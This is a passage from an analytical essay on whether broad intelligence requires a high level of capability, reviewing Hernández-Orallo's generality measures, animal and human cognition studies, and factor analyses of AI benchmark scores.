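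He also simulated this pressure with 200 randomly generated individuals and 200 tasks. With no selection, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.01. Keeping only the individuals with above-average capability raised it only to 0.08. When he kept only those whose successes took less than twice the minimum possible effort, the correlation was 0.39, and with both kinds of selection it was 0.62. A strong correlation in animals or commercial AI systems could therefore come from the pressure to use resources well, so it wouldn't show that a general system has to be highly capable.

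### Mazes and letter series

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes to 496 people. Each maze was a lattice with dots, and people had to find a route that collected as many dots as possible. The researchers calculated each maze's difficulty from features such as its size, the density of the dots and the number of steps. The correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.03, so people's overall performance did not help predict how general they were. Average generality was only 0.31, and 66 people had negative scores. Some of these people may have used a strategy that suited only certain mazes, such as always going for the nearest dots.

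The result depends on using the normalised score. In his 2018 slides, Hernández-Orallo reported a correlation of −0.53 between capability and raw spread for 496 people who did these mazes, so more capable people tended to be more general. Part of that link is automatic when a test has a maximum difficulty, because someone who solves nearly everything has few failures, which limits their spread. Normalisation corrects for this by comparing each person's spread with what was possible at their level of capability.

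In the letter-series test, people had to continue a sequence of letters or fill in a missing one. Difficulty was based on the shortest program that could generate the series and how long that program would take to run. Among 48 people, the correlation between capability and generality was 0.36, so more capable people tended to be somewhat more general. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

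Adding 12 computer programs lowered the correlation to 0.32. Two of the programs looked for regular steps through the alphabet and did very well overall, but were less general than most of the people. They could solve difficult series that followed this kind of pattern, but failed on simple series that followed another kind. They clearly had a high level without breadth, even within one small domain. MagicHaskeller, which its developers had not designed for letter series, was about as capable and as general as a typical person.

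Several other programs gave the same letter every time. Most had low generality, as they should, but the program that always answered "a" did not, because "a" happened to be correct for a few easy series. On the graph, it looked like a general system of very low capability. When a test has few easy tasks, a couple of lucky answers can make a system look broad at a low level.

### Recognising objects and classifying flowers

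Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalysed an object-recognition experiment on people, macaques and six artificial neural networks. Each saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects the picture had shown. More distortion made the task harder. Here capability and generality had a correlation of 0.92, and people scored highest on both.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the setting alone might explain this result. The pictures covered only a small range of difficulties, so a capable group could solve nearly all the easier ones and look very general. There were also only eight groups, and the scores were group averages, from 1,472 people in one case and five monkeys in another. Later in the paper they cite object recognition as a case in which limited resources create a strong correlation, but their own warning makes this result poor evidence for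 that.

In the flower experiment, 419 machine-learning programs classified a standard set of 150 irises into three species from the sizes of their petals and sepals. When a flower's difficulty was measured by how many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to other species, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32. When difficulty was measured by how many questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the correlation for the same programs and flowers was 0.11.

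The most capable program also changed, from a neural network to a simpler statistical method. Someone who saw only one of the two analyses could conclude that more capable classifiers are less general or slightly more general, depending on which one they saw.

### The other tests

The paper reports correlations between capability and normalised generality for several other groups.

| Test | Who took it | Correlation |
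|---|---|---|
| Telling new smells from remembered ones | 10 rats | 0.16 |
| World Computer Chess Championship, 2005 | 12 programs | 0.09 |
| World Computer Chess Championship, 2015 | 9 programs | 0.32 |
| Atari video games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | −0.01 or −0.17 |
| General video game competition | 23 AI systems | 0.02 |
| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | 0.13 |
| Primate Cognition Test Battery | Humans, chimpanzees and orangutans | 0.14 |

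The rats had to remember up to 72 smells. Most did about as well with many smells as with few, although one would expect them to fail once there were too many. The rats therefore had low generality, but this may only mean that the number of smells is a bad measure of difficulty for a rat.

The remaining tests had no independent measure of difficulty, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues derived one from the results of the participants or of a comparison group. In chess, for example, an opponent's difficulty was its final score in the tournament. Zappa, the 2005 winner, won every game except a draw with the last-placed program, Fute, which lost all its other games. That draw was therefore a failure at the easiest task in the tournament. This method is convenient, but it makes a program's scores depend on which other programs entered, a dependence the original measure was designed to avoid.

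Outside object recognition, all the correlations lie between −0.32 and 0.36. This supports the view that capability and generality can vary fairly independently within a single test. It is only weak evidence that breadth and level are independent across intelligent systems in general, because each group was small or had similar members, and most of the tests covered one narrow kind of task.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

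Spearman's law of diminishing returns, an old finding about human intelligence, seems to suggest that more able people are less general. Spearman compared people of normal ability with people of low ability and found that scores on different tests had an average correlation of 0.78 in the low-ability group but only 0.47 in the normal-ability group. The general factor, g, therefore accounted for less of the variation in scores among the more able people.

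Spearman thought that hard problems require a combination of specific skills, so general ability matters less for them. The psychologists Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel suggested that a weakness in some central mental process would limit all of a person's abilities to a similar level, while people without that weakness would have more varied abilities.

Others think the tests themselves produce this pattern. Gerard Fogarty and Lazar Stankov gave harder problems to abler people and easier ones to the less able. Contrary to the law, the correlations were somewhat higher in the abler group. Arthur Jensen pointed out that abler groups tend to have less varied scores, which by itself lowers correlations.

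Hernández-Orallo's *I.G* explains how this could happen even if everyone were fully general. Suppose each person solves everything up to a personal limit of difficulty, and everyone takes the same tests. The abler group will solve nearly all the questions, so its members will differ only on the few hardest ones, and the correlations will be lower. Adjusting the difficulty to suit each group removes the effect.

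Hernández-Orallo and colleagues restate the law to say that more capable individuals should be less general, which would give a negative correlation between capability and generality. They found only one clearly negative correlation, for the irises with the first definition of difficulty, and conclude that their experiments do not support the law in this form.

This doesn't refute Spearman's original law, which was about groups. Fully general individuals will produce positive correlations between tests, but so can individuals who are not general at all. For example, if one person solves 40% of problems at every difficulty and another solves 80%, the second will tend to do better on every test.

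The 2019 paper tested the original form of the law on two groups of AI programs. The first came from the 2015 general video game competition. The second contained very simple programs acting in artificial worlds, each a row of cells that changed by a fixed rule. The law did not appear in either group, but the results did not clearly support the opposite law either.

If the law held for individuals, a very intelligent system would tend to lose generality, and AGI builders would face a trade-off. The lack of evidence for the law is somewhat reassuring, but it has little bearing on whether a system needs high intelligence to be general.

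### What the measure depends on

The irises show that the choice of difficulty scale can change the result, and even stretching the same scale can change it. Suppose an all-rounder solves everything up to difficulty 5, and a specialist solves only the tasks from 6 to 10. Their capabilities are 5 and 4. Replacing each difficulty h with h²/10 keeps the tasks in the same order and the same overall range, but it lowers the all-rounder's capability to 2.5 and raises the specialist's to 6.4. The all-rounder still has no gaps, so it is still fully general, but it is now less capable than the specialist.

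Hernández-Orallo says some scales make more sense than others, especially if their units can be added. Units can plausibly be added when they count items in memory or steps in a calculation. It is much harder to say how many units of difficulty separate a joke from a tax return, but a measure of breadth across all cognitive tasks would require such comparisons.

A more serious problem for applying the results to AGI is that the tests were narrow. A person with a generality of +1 on the mazes can solve every maze up to some difficulty but may be unable to read. The video games and primate tests were more varied, but they also covered a small part of what people mean by general intelligence.

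All the experiments also measured what the participants could already do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues believe the method could be extended to learning breadth by treating learning each new skill as a task. Its difficulty would then depend on how much practice and help the learner got, and on which other skills it already had. An animal can't learn to search for food, for example, until it can recognise food. A single scale of difficulty would have to become a network of skills that depend on each other. They describe this work as a research programme for years to come.

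### A different formula for spread

Dhar and colleagues, who argue for evaluating generality instead of intelligence, credit the 2021 paper for their measure of generality. But their formula for spread is different:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² × ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. The new formula measures how far a system's successes lie from their own average, whereas the original measures how far they are from filling the easy end of the scale. For a system that solves everything up to difficulty c, the new formula gives S² = c³/12, which increases with capability.

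| System | Generality, original formula | Generality, Dhar and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 3 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| Everything up to 6 | Unlimited | 0.24 |
| Only tasks from 7 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

Under the new formula, a system that can do everything up to 6 is less general than one that stops at 3, even though it can do more. The specialist that can do only hard tasks is as general as the simple all-rounder. Dhar and colleagues say they want to measure success on easier tasks followed by a clean decline, and neither result fits that description. The original formula does, so the mistake is easy to correct and does not affect their wider argument. But anyone who used their version to test whether breadth requires intelligence would find that greater ability appeared to reduce breadth, only because of the formula.

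### Scales for many kinds of demand

Hernández-Orallo and a larger group have since tried to measure difficulty in a way that works across domains. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe their method, ADeLe, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published a version in 2026. ADeLe has 18 scales, each for one kind of demand a task can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might be at level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

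Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, after checking that its ratings agreed well with those of five people. They then gave the questions to 15 language models. To find a model's ability on one scale, they used only questions that demanded at least as much on that scale as on any other, and plotted the model's success rate against the level of demand. The model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

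An ability score of this kind doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama got 62% of the natural science questions right. If the testers had repeated the hardest ones 500 times, its average would have fallen below 40%, but its ability score would still have been 4.3. Unlike g, the score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. One of the scales covers task length, so ten simple sums in one question don't count as harder arithmetic than a single sum.

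The result is a profile of 18 abilities, with no overall figure for generality. The profile shows exactly where a system is weak. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low and its strength on the third scale does not make up for this. In a 2026 article on the method, the ADeLe Team argue that a single score explains and predicts much less than a profile does.

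The first version of ADeLe used only text, had few difficult questions about space or social life, and tested models available by early 2025. It also can't yet show how independently abilities vary. High demands often occurred together in its questions, and the scale for learning and abstraction correlated above 0.8 with two others. If that is typical of difficult tasks, a system with one weak ability will fail at many of them, and only a system with a fairly high level in every ability will be able to do a wide range. But Zhou and colleagues took their questions from existing AI tests, whose designers seldom tried to isolate single abilities, so the correlations may reflect those tests more than cognitive work in general.

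## What do animals and people show?

The argument about mice and people with PhDs left it unclear whether animals have less of the same general ability that people have, or lack some kinds of ability altogether. Much of the relevant evidence comes from research on a different question, whether animals have a general factor like the one in human test scores.

### Instinct and learning

Some clever-looking behaviour needs no general ability. A digging wasp measures a hole in a series of actions before it puts a larva and some prey inside. If anything interrupts the wasp, it has to start the series again. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) give this example in *The evolution of general intelligence*, a review of research on animals, and suggest that biologists should assume an animal's mind is a collection of such single-purpose mechanisms until the evidence shows otherwise. Some birds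 that store food, for instance, have an excellent memory for places but no comparable advantage at other tasks. Like Deep Blue, they have a high level of ability but little breadth.

An animal with many mechanisms of this kind could have considerable skill breadth but almost no learning breadth. Such an animal is hard to identify from its behavior, because learned skills can also become fast and automatic with practice. Burkart and colleagues consider variation between similar populations a better sign of learning. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities don't. The two groups presumably have much the same natural ability, so a difference in skill breadth need not come from a difference in intelligence.

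### The general factor within a species

If the members of a species differ in some general ability, those that do well on one test should tend to do well on others. The usual tests for mice cover fear learning, avoidance, mazes, smells and finding the way in water. These are some of the results that Burkart and colleagues collected:

| Animals | Tests | Variation due to the leading factor |
|---|---|---|
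| 56 mice | 5 | 38% |
| 30 rhesus macaques | 6 | 48% |
| 11 bowerbirds | 6 | 44% |
| 16 New Zealand robins | 6 | 34% |
| 68 border collies | 6 | 17% |

Most of these figures are close to the roughly 40% typical of people, but they overstate how closely the tests are related. If every pair of k tests has a correlation of r, the leading component accounts for (1 + (k − 1) × r)/k of the variation. With five uncorrelated tests, it would still account for 20%.

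*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests and found an average of only 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. With five tests, an average correlation of 0.185 gives a leading component that explains 35% of the variation in scores, about what researchers find in mice. Yet animals' scores on one test would predict only about 3% of the variation in their scores on another. In a set of ten human tests, a leading component that explains 40% of the variation implies an average correlation of about 0.33.

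Poirier and colleagues conclude that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak. Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024) report in *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* that other researchers reanalysed an extended version of the same data and found a general factor that accounted for 30% of the variation across 12 kinds of animal. The disagreement is partly about how to summarize the data. The true correlations may also be higher than 0.185, because animals' scores contain a lot of chance variation. If chance accounted for half the variation in every test, the correlation without it would be 0.37.

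A general factor may also arise from causes that have little to do with intelligence. Female marmosets and tamarins have done better than males at solving problems, but they are also keener on food, and in one study the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for attention to the task. Mice provide better evidence that the factor reflects intelligence. In a study of 43 mice, neither fear, general activity nor sensory ability explained the general factor. In other experiments, mice with higher general scores were better at simple reasoning tasks, and training their working memory raised their general scores.

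Several commentaries appeared with the review. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that g is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", and that a pattern in the scores doesn't show how general the underlying mental processes are. Arden and Zietsch make a similar point in the title of their commentary, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (2017). In *Domains of generality*, Buskell and Halina argue that the review uses several non-equivalent ideas of general intelligence.

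These objections are right about breadth, since a species that can do only a few things can still have a strong g. For example, a disease that affected the whole brain could produce one by making the sick animals worse at those few things.

*General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, points out that tests may also correlate because animals use the same associative learning to do all of them. The study presents this as how g could appear without a truly general ability. But if one simple mechanism lets an animal learn about mazes, colours and smells, the animal can learn fairly broadly at a low level of intelligence.

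The most direct test would be to teach animals a solution in one domain and see whether they could apply it in another. Burkart and colleagues recommend this test, but they found no study of rodents or primates that checked whether animals with higher general scores transfer more of what they learn.

### Differences between primate species

Comparisons between species show a much stronger pattern. In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from each other, using tools and extracting hidden food. They added reports of deception from an existing collection and adjusted the counts for how much researchers had studied each species.

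Across 62 species, the correlations between the five measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and averaged about 0.60. A single component accounted for 65% of the variation. These figures are high partly because species differ from each other far more than members of one species do.

Two kinds of monkey may both use tools only because their common ancestor did, so related species are not independent evidence. When Reader and colleagues corrected for ancestry, the component still accounted for 53%. Leaving out the great apes made little difference. High scores seem to have evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes, so the pattern does not come from one unusual branch of the family tree.

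The scores also accounted for 36% of the variation in laboratory performance among 18 groups of primates. The scores rose with three of the four measures of brain size tested, but had no relationship with the fourth.

In these results, primate species that often use tools also tend to learn from others and invent new behaviour. This counts against the idea that each species is a specialist with its own strengths. A low-scoring monkey looks more like a weaker generalist than an animal with one talent. However, the study counted reports of behaviour and did not grade its difficulty, so a species could have a high count because it solves many kinds of problem, solves harder ones, or solves the same few very often.

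Reader and colleagues suggest that larger brains improve both the sophistication of flexible behaviour and "the variety of problems to which it is applied". If so, breadth and level have increased together in primates. But reports from the wild can underestimate what a species is able to learn. For example, rooks apparently don't use tools in the wild but do in captivity.

Some laboratory evidence agrees with the survey and some doesn't. Burkart and colleagues describe an analysis of 24 groups of primates and nine kinds of test, in which a single scale correctly predicted 85% of the rankings. But *A Modular Mind?*, which used individual results from 99 animals of seven species on 17 tasks, found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues suspect that the individual scores were too noisy and the species too similar. They may be right, but the positive results are less convincing if researchers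 can explain away negative ones this easily.

Even a perfect correlation across primates would not show that breadth requires a high level. All primates have to find food, avoid predators and fuel a brain that uses a lot of energy. These pressures could have led natural selection to improve breadth and level together, much as selection for efficient use of effort linked generality with capability in Hernández-Orallo's simulation. Correcting for ancestry removes similarities inherited from a common ancestor, but not those caused by shared pressures.

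### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

Humans can do a much wider range of things than other apes, but they may not have gained this range by improving at everything. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on 16 tasks. The physical tasks involved tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and understanding tools. The social tasks included copying a solution, understanding pointing and following someone's gaze.

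The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than the orangutans. On the social tasks, the children did better than both ape species. If humans simply had more of one general ability, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task. The results fit the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which Herrmann and colleagues had designed the experiment to test. According to this hypothesis, humans have a special set of early social skills for taking part in a culture and exchanging knowledge.

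On this account, humans first gained a better way to learn from each other, rather than higher ability across the board, and breadth came later. A child who can learn from other people doesn't have to invent counting or discover how to sail, and each generation can add to what the last one knew. People today can program computers and fly aircraft, which nobody could do 500 years ago, although human brains have hardly changed in that time.

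The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence for this account. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, whereas the children were still early in their development, and human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems. The testers were also human, which may have helped the children with the social tasks.

The tasks may also have been too easy to reveal differences in level. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable with those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. Monkeys and ravens may be as capable as apes, or the tests may cover too narrow a range of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that researchers choose a narrow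 range for animal tests so that the scores will vary.

The same tests also produced conflicting results about the general factor. A later analysis by Herrmann's group found no such factor in either the chimpanzees or the children. Another team gave 13 of the tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found one, with an estimated heritability of 53%. Because a general factor is well established in people, its absence from the children's results suggests a problem with the tests or the analysis.

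Learning from others also can't be the whole explanation. MacLean (2016) distinguishes how accumulated culture affects human thinking from how humans became so cultural. Other apes live in groups and learn from each other, but none has built up anything like human culture. Something in the human brain must have made the difference. It could have been a narrow social skill or a more general improvement that the tests failed to detect.

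### Very small brains

Experiments with bees suggest that flexible learning doesn't need a powerful brain. A honeybee has about a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London trained bumblebees to roll a small ball to a marked spot in return for sugar water, a task unlike anything in a bumblebee's normal life. Bees that had watched another bee do it learned better than bees that had not.

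In a 2023 experiment that Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues describe, honeybees had to solve three kinds of problem, some with colours and others with smells:

- **Association:** one colour or smell led to sugar and the other to a bitter liquid.
- **Reversal:** the experimenters then swapped the two, so the bees had to unlearn what they knew.
- **Negative patterning:** either of two signals led to sugar when it appeared alone, but the two together did not.

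The last problem is hard for a simple learner, because a bee that added up the attractions of the two signals would find the pair more attractive than either alone. To solve the problem, a bee has to treat the combination as something different from its parts.

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues reanalysed the results and found a general factor that accounted for 46.8% of the variation with colours and 52.3% with smells. They present this as the first potential demonstration of general cognitive ability in an invertebrate. The evidence is very limited, because there were only about 29 bees in the colour group and 21 in the smell group. The original researchers thought such small samples would hide any general factor.

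A single factor will usually fit the correlations among three tests. In this experiment, the factor was almost the same as the score on the association problem, correlating with it at 0.94 for colours and 0.997 for smells. Different bees did the colour and smell problems, so the experiment could not show whether a bee that was good with colours was also good with smells.

The bees' success at the tasks is more relevant than their general factor because it shows that a tiny brain can learn several kinds of rule through more than one sense. But all three problems involve learning which signals lead to food, which bees do whenever they visit flowers. A sceptic can also describe ball-rolling as a combination of natural movements that the trainers rewarded. Bees may therefore have some learning breadth at a low level, but they are not a clear example of a very broad mind.

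*Arthropod Intelligence?* notes that jumping spiders have brains that would fit on a pinhead, yet often behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a vertebrate. But complex behaviour can also come from a specialized mechanism, which needs little brain tissue. To show that a spider had general intelligence, researchers would have to test it on problems unlike those its ancestors faced.

### Savants

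Savants have an outstanding skill and a disability that limits much of their everyday life. Their skills are usually in a few areas, such as music, drawing, arithmetic and calendar calculation. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied Christopher, a man who could not live independently but could read, write or converse in more than fifteen languages.

Savants show that a person can reach a very high level in one domain while remaining below average in many others. Their abilities are still much broader than a chess program's. Most savants can recognise faces, find things around the house and hold some kind of conversation, so their abilities are narrow only compared with other people's.

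A savant's skill may also need less general ability than it seems. Some savants can name the day of the week for any date. There are only 14 possible calendars, because a year can begin on any of seven days and may or may not be a leap year, and between 1901 and 2099 the pattern repeats every 28 years. Someone who spent thousands of hours studying calendars could learn these regularities without being good at mathematics. By Chollet's definition, a skill that took so much practice would be weak evidence of intelligence.

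Savants confirm that a high level of ability in one area does not guarantee breadth. They provide no evidence about whether breadth requires a high level, because their general abilities are weaker than their special skills.

### People with low test scores

The opposite case, broad ability with a low IQ score, is much more common. The average IQ score is 100, and about one person in 44 scores below 70. Many of these people speak fluently, have friends, cook, travel and hold jobs. They can make plans and change them, for example by asking for another route when a bus doesn't come. A diagnosis of intellectual disability requires significant difficulty with everyday life as well as a low score.

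A person who can do all this has far broader abilities than any chess program, despite having a much lower measured IQ than most people. This is good evidence that general intelligence does not require an average human IQ.

Some people with low IQ scores manage well, but this doesn't show that a general mind could have very little intelligence. An IQ score compares people with each other, and someone with a score of 65 can still use language in ways that no other animal can. Support from other people may also make up for some weaknesses. For example, a person who manages well at work may rely on a supervisor to plan the day.

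Breadth does shrink when an intellectual disability is severe enough. People with profound disabilities may never learn to speak and often need help with almost everything. This is consistent with the idea that a mind needs some minimum level of intelligence to be very broad. But the genetic conditions and injuries that cause these disabilities can damage many parts of the brain, so lower intelligence may not be the cause of the lost breadth.

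People with low IQ scores inherit the same basic kind of brain as everyone else. Evolution has equipped that brain for language, social life and learning from others, and a low IQ may leave much of this intact. An artificial system with the same scores would not automatically have those abilities. The human cases show that a broad range of abilities can survive a considerable drop in intelligence, but not that a system could acquire that range at the same level of intelligence without a similar inheritance.

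## Do breadth and level come apart in AI systems?

AI systems don't inherit a brain that could keep them broad even when their intelligence is low, although language models do learn from text that people wrote. They also vary in design far more than people do. These differences make them a useful test of how little intelligence a broad system can have. Developers have built both narrow experts and weak generalists.

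### Narrow experts and weak generalists

Like Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaFold, two programs from the company DeepMind, have a very high level and almost no breadth. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016, but it could only play Go. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory could take months or years, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold can't play Go or answer a question in English.

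DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, could do many kinds of tasks but did some of them poorly. Its developers trained one neural network on 604 tasks, and the same network could play Atari games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of the tasks, it got at least half of an expert's score, on a scale where acting at random scores zero. But its conversation was often shallow or wrong.

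Gato was less broad than its count of 604 tasks suggests, because roughly 250 of them were set in a single three-dimensional game world. Gato also had more skill breadth than learning breadth. It learned mostly by imitating recordings of expert performance, and when its developers trained it on new tasks, the earlier training did not always help. For example, it did not help Gato learn the Atari game Boxing, perhaps because the game looked so unlike everything else Gato had seen.

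OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 is a better example of breadth at a low level because nobody trained it separately for each task. Given a few examples in its input, it could translate, answer questions, unscramble words or write a short news article. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about one in ten five-digit sums right. If performing a task to a modest standard is enough for it to count, GPT-3 had considerable skill breadth and even some learning breadth, though it performed well below the level of an educated adult at most things.

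GPT-3 and Gato therefore support the claim that an individual system can be broad without performing at a high level, which is the kind of separation that matters for AGI. They don't show that a system could be as broad as a person at such a low level, because there were many kinds of task that neither could do at all, such as completing a project that takes several days.

Neither system stayed among the best for long, because later language models were both broader and more capable. Language models have even overtaken specialized systems in robotics. Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, ranks language models first and second in its index *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every design made specifically for controlling robots.

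### One general factor or several?

Researchers have used the psychologists' method to study how abilities are related across many AI models. They treat each model as a pupil and each benchmark, a standard set of test questions, as a school subject.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 early models, many of them different sizes of the same design. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied 77 models from 21 families, all with only their basic training on text. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies, leaving 591. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026)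 used published scores for 156 newer models.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% by three factors |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by the leading component |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by a general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by a single factor |

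*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for a similar share of the variation, almost 70%, and that up to three factors are stronger than chance would produce. Most of these general factors are stronger than the one in people, which usually accounts for 40 to 50%.

Part of the difference comes from the tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that models don't get tired, so researchers can give them hundreds of questions per test and measure each ability very precisely. Human scores contain more chance error, which lowers correlations. But when Ilić and Gignac used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation was still 0.63, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Their tests were also rather alike. All used text, none tested spatial ability, and three tests of knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or higher, so they were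 practically the same test.

Burnell and colleagues' three factors were comprehension, reasoning and the prediction of ordinary text. The *ADELE technical blog* cites the conflict between finding three factors and finding one as a sign that factor analysis isn't yet suitable for AI models, partly because the tests don't cover enough kinds of ability. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with text prediction, and correlated factors can have a more general factor above them, as they do in the usual theory of human abilities.

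The abilities sometimes moved in opposite directions. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) but to predict ordinary text worse (−0.50). Twenty-nine models are too few for much confidence, and the three-factor statistical model fitted the data poorly. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that developers can only raise or lower all of a model's abilities together.

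Ilić and Gignac also discuss a proposal to define AGI by these correlations instead of by a level of ability. General intelligence appears among people at every level of ability, so on this view AGI could appear among AI systems at every level too. AGI would then not require high intelligence, but the term would mean something different, since a strong general factor doesn't require breadth. Ilić and Gignac don't call their own factor AGI, because they would expect real AGI to include spatial as well as verbal abilities.

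### One number for each model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and gave each model a single number for its capability. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only some of the tests, so the method had to compare models that had few tests in common. It predicts each score from three quantities:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

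C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the result into a share between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, their predicted scores would be 23% and 88%.

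If this formula were exactly right, a model's level would determine its breadth. Suppose a benchmark is within a model's range when the model gets at least half of it right. GPT-4's range would then include every benchmark with a difficulty up to 1.60, and GPT-5's would include every benchmark up to 2.65. No model could be broader than another without also being more capable. By Hernández-Orallo's measure, every model would be fully general up to its own limit, and models would differ only in how high that limit is.

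Even then, a general system would not have to be highly capable. A model with a capability of 1 would be a weak generalist, able to do all the easy tasks but none of the hard ones. A strong general factor makes such systems common, because models that are weak at one thing tend to be about equally weak at the rest. But it also means the weakest models will pass very few tests, so their breadth will be small on any list that includes hard tasks.

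The formula is an approximation. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't really capture a model's abilities and say they used one for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the same scores went into the estimates. The errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

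Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI says the index can compare models released years apart, even if the newer ones get nearly full marks on every test the older ones took. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched soon afterwards.

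### Why models improve at everything together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that have to be improved separately, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

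In the deep world, a developer who wanted a broader system would have to make it more intelligent, whereas in the contingent world, the developer could add breadth one task at a time and choose how much ability to give the system in each domain.

The general factor accounted for about half the variation in scores, and Epoch AI looked for evidence in the rest. The next component was only just stronger than chance. Models scored highest on it if they were good at long computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on making Claude good at programming and similar work, and this had not made it exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI regards this as slight evidence for the contingent world, and it is limited by the age of the models, since the newest of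 those ten was GPT-5.

Some evidence also supports the deep world. The first successful language models overtook specialized programs at many language tasks after being trained only to predict ordinary web text. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, each tenfold increase in training computation raised the leading component, a measure of general performance, by about the same amount. But more computation could improve many separate abilities at once, just as more rain helps both wheat and beans grow.

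Differences in release date also strengthen the factor. Epoch AI points out that they partly explain the median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks, since one of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by predicting 19 models' scores on five benchmarks from their release dates and analysing only the differences from the predictions. The leading component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time therefore explains some of the factor, but models that scored higher than predicted on one benchmark still usually did so on the others.

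He also suggests that models have become more specialized, and gives two reasons for thinking so. One is that the leading component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024. However, the later group had only four models, and if four models take four unrelated tests, the leading component will account for about 60% of the variation on average by chance. The drop to 64% is therefore hardly evidence of specialization.

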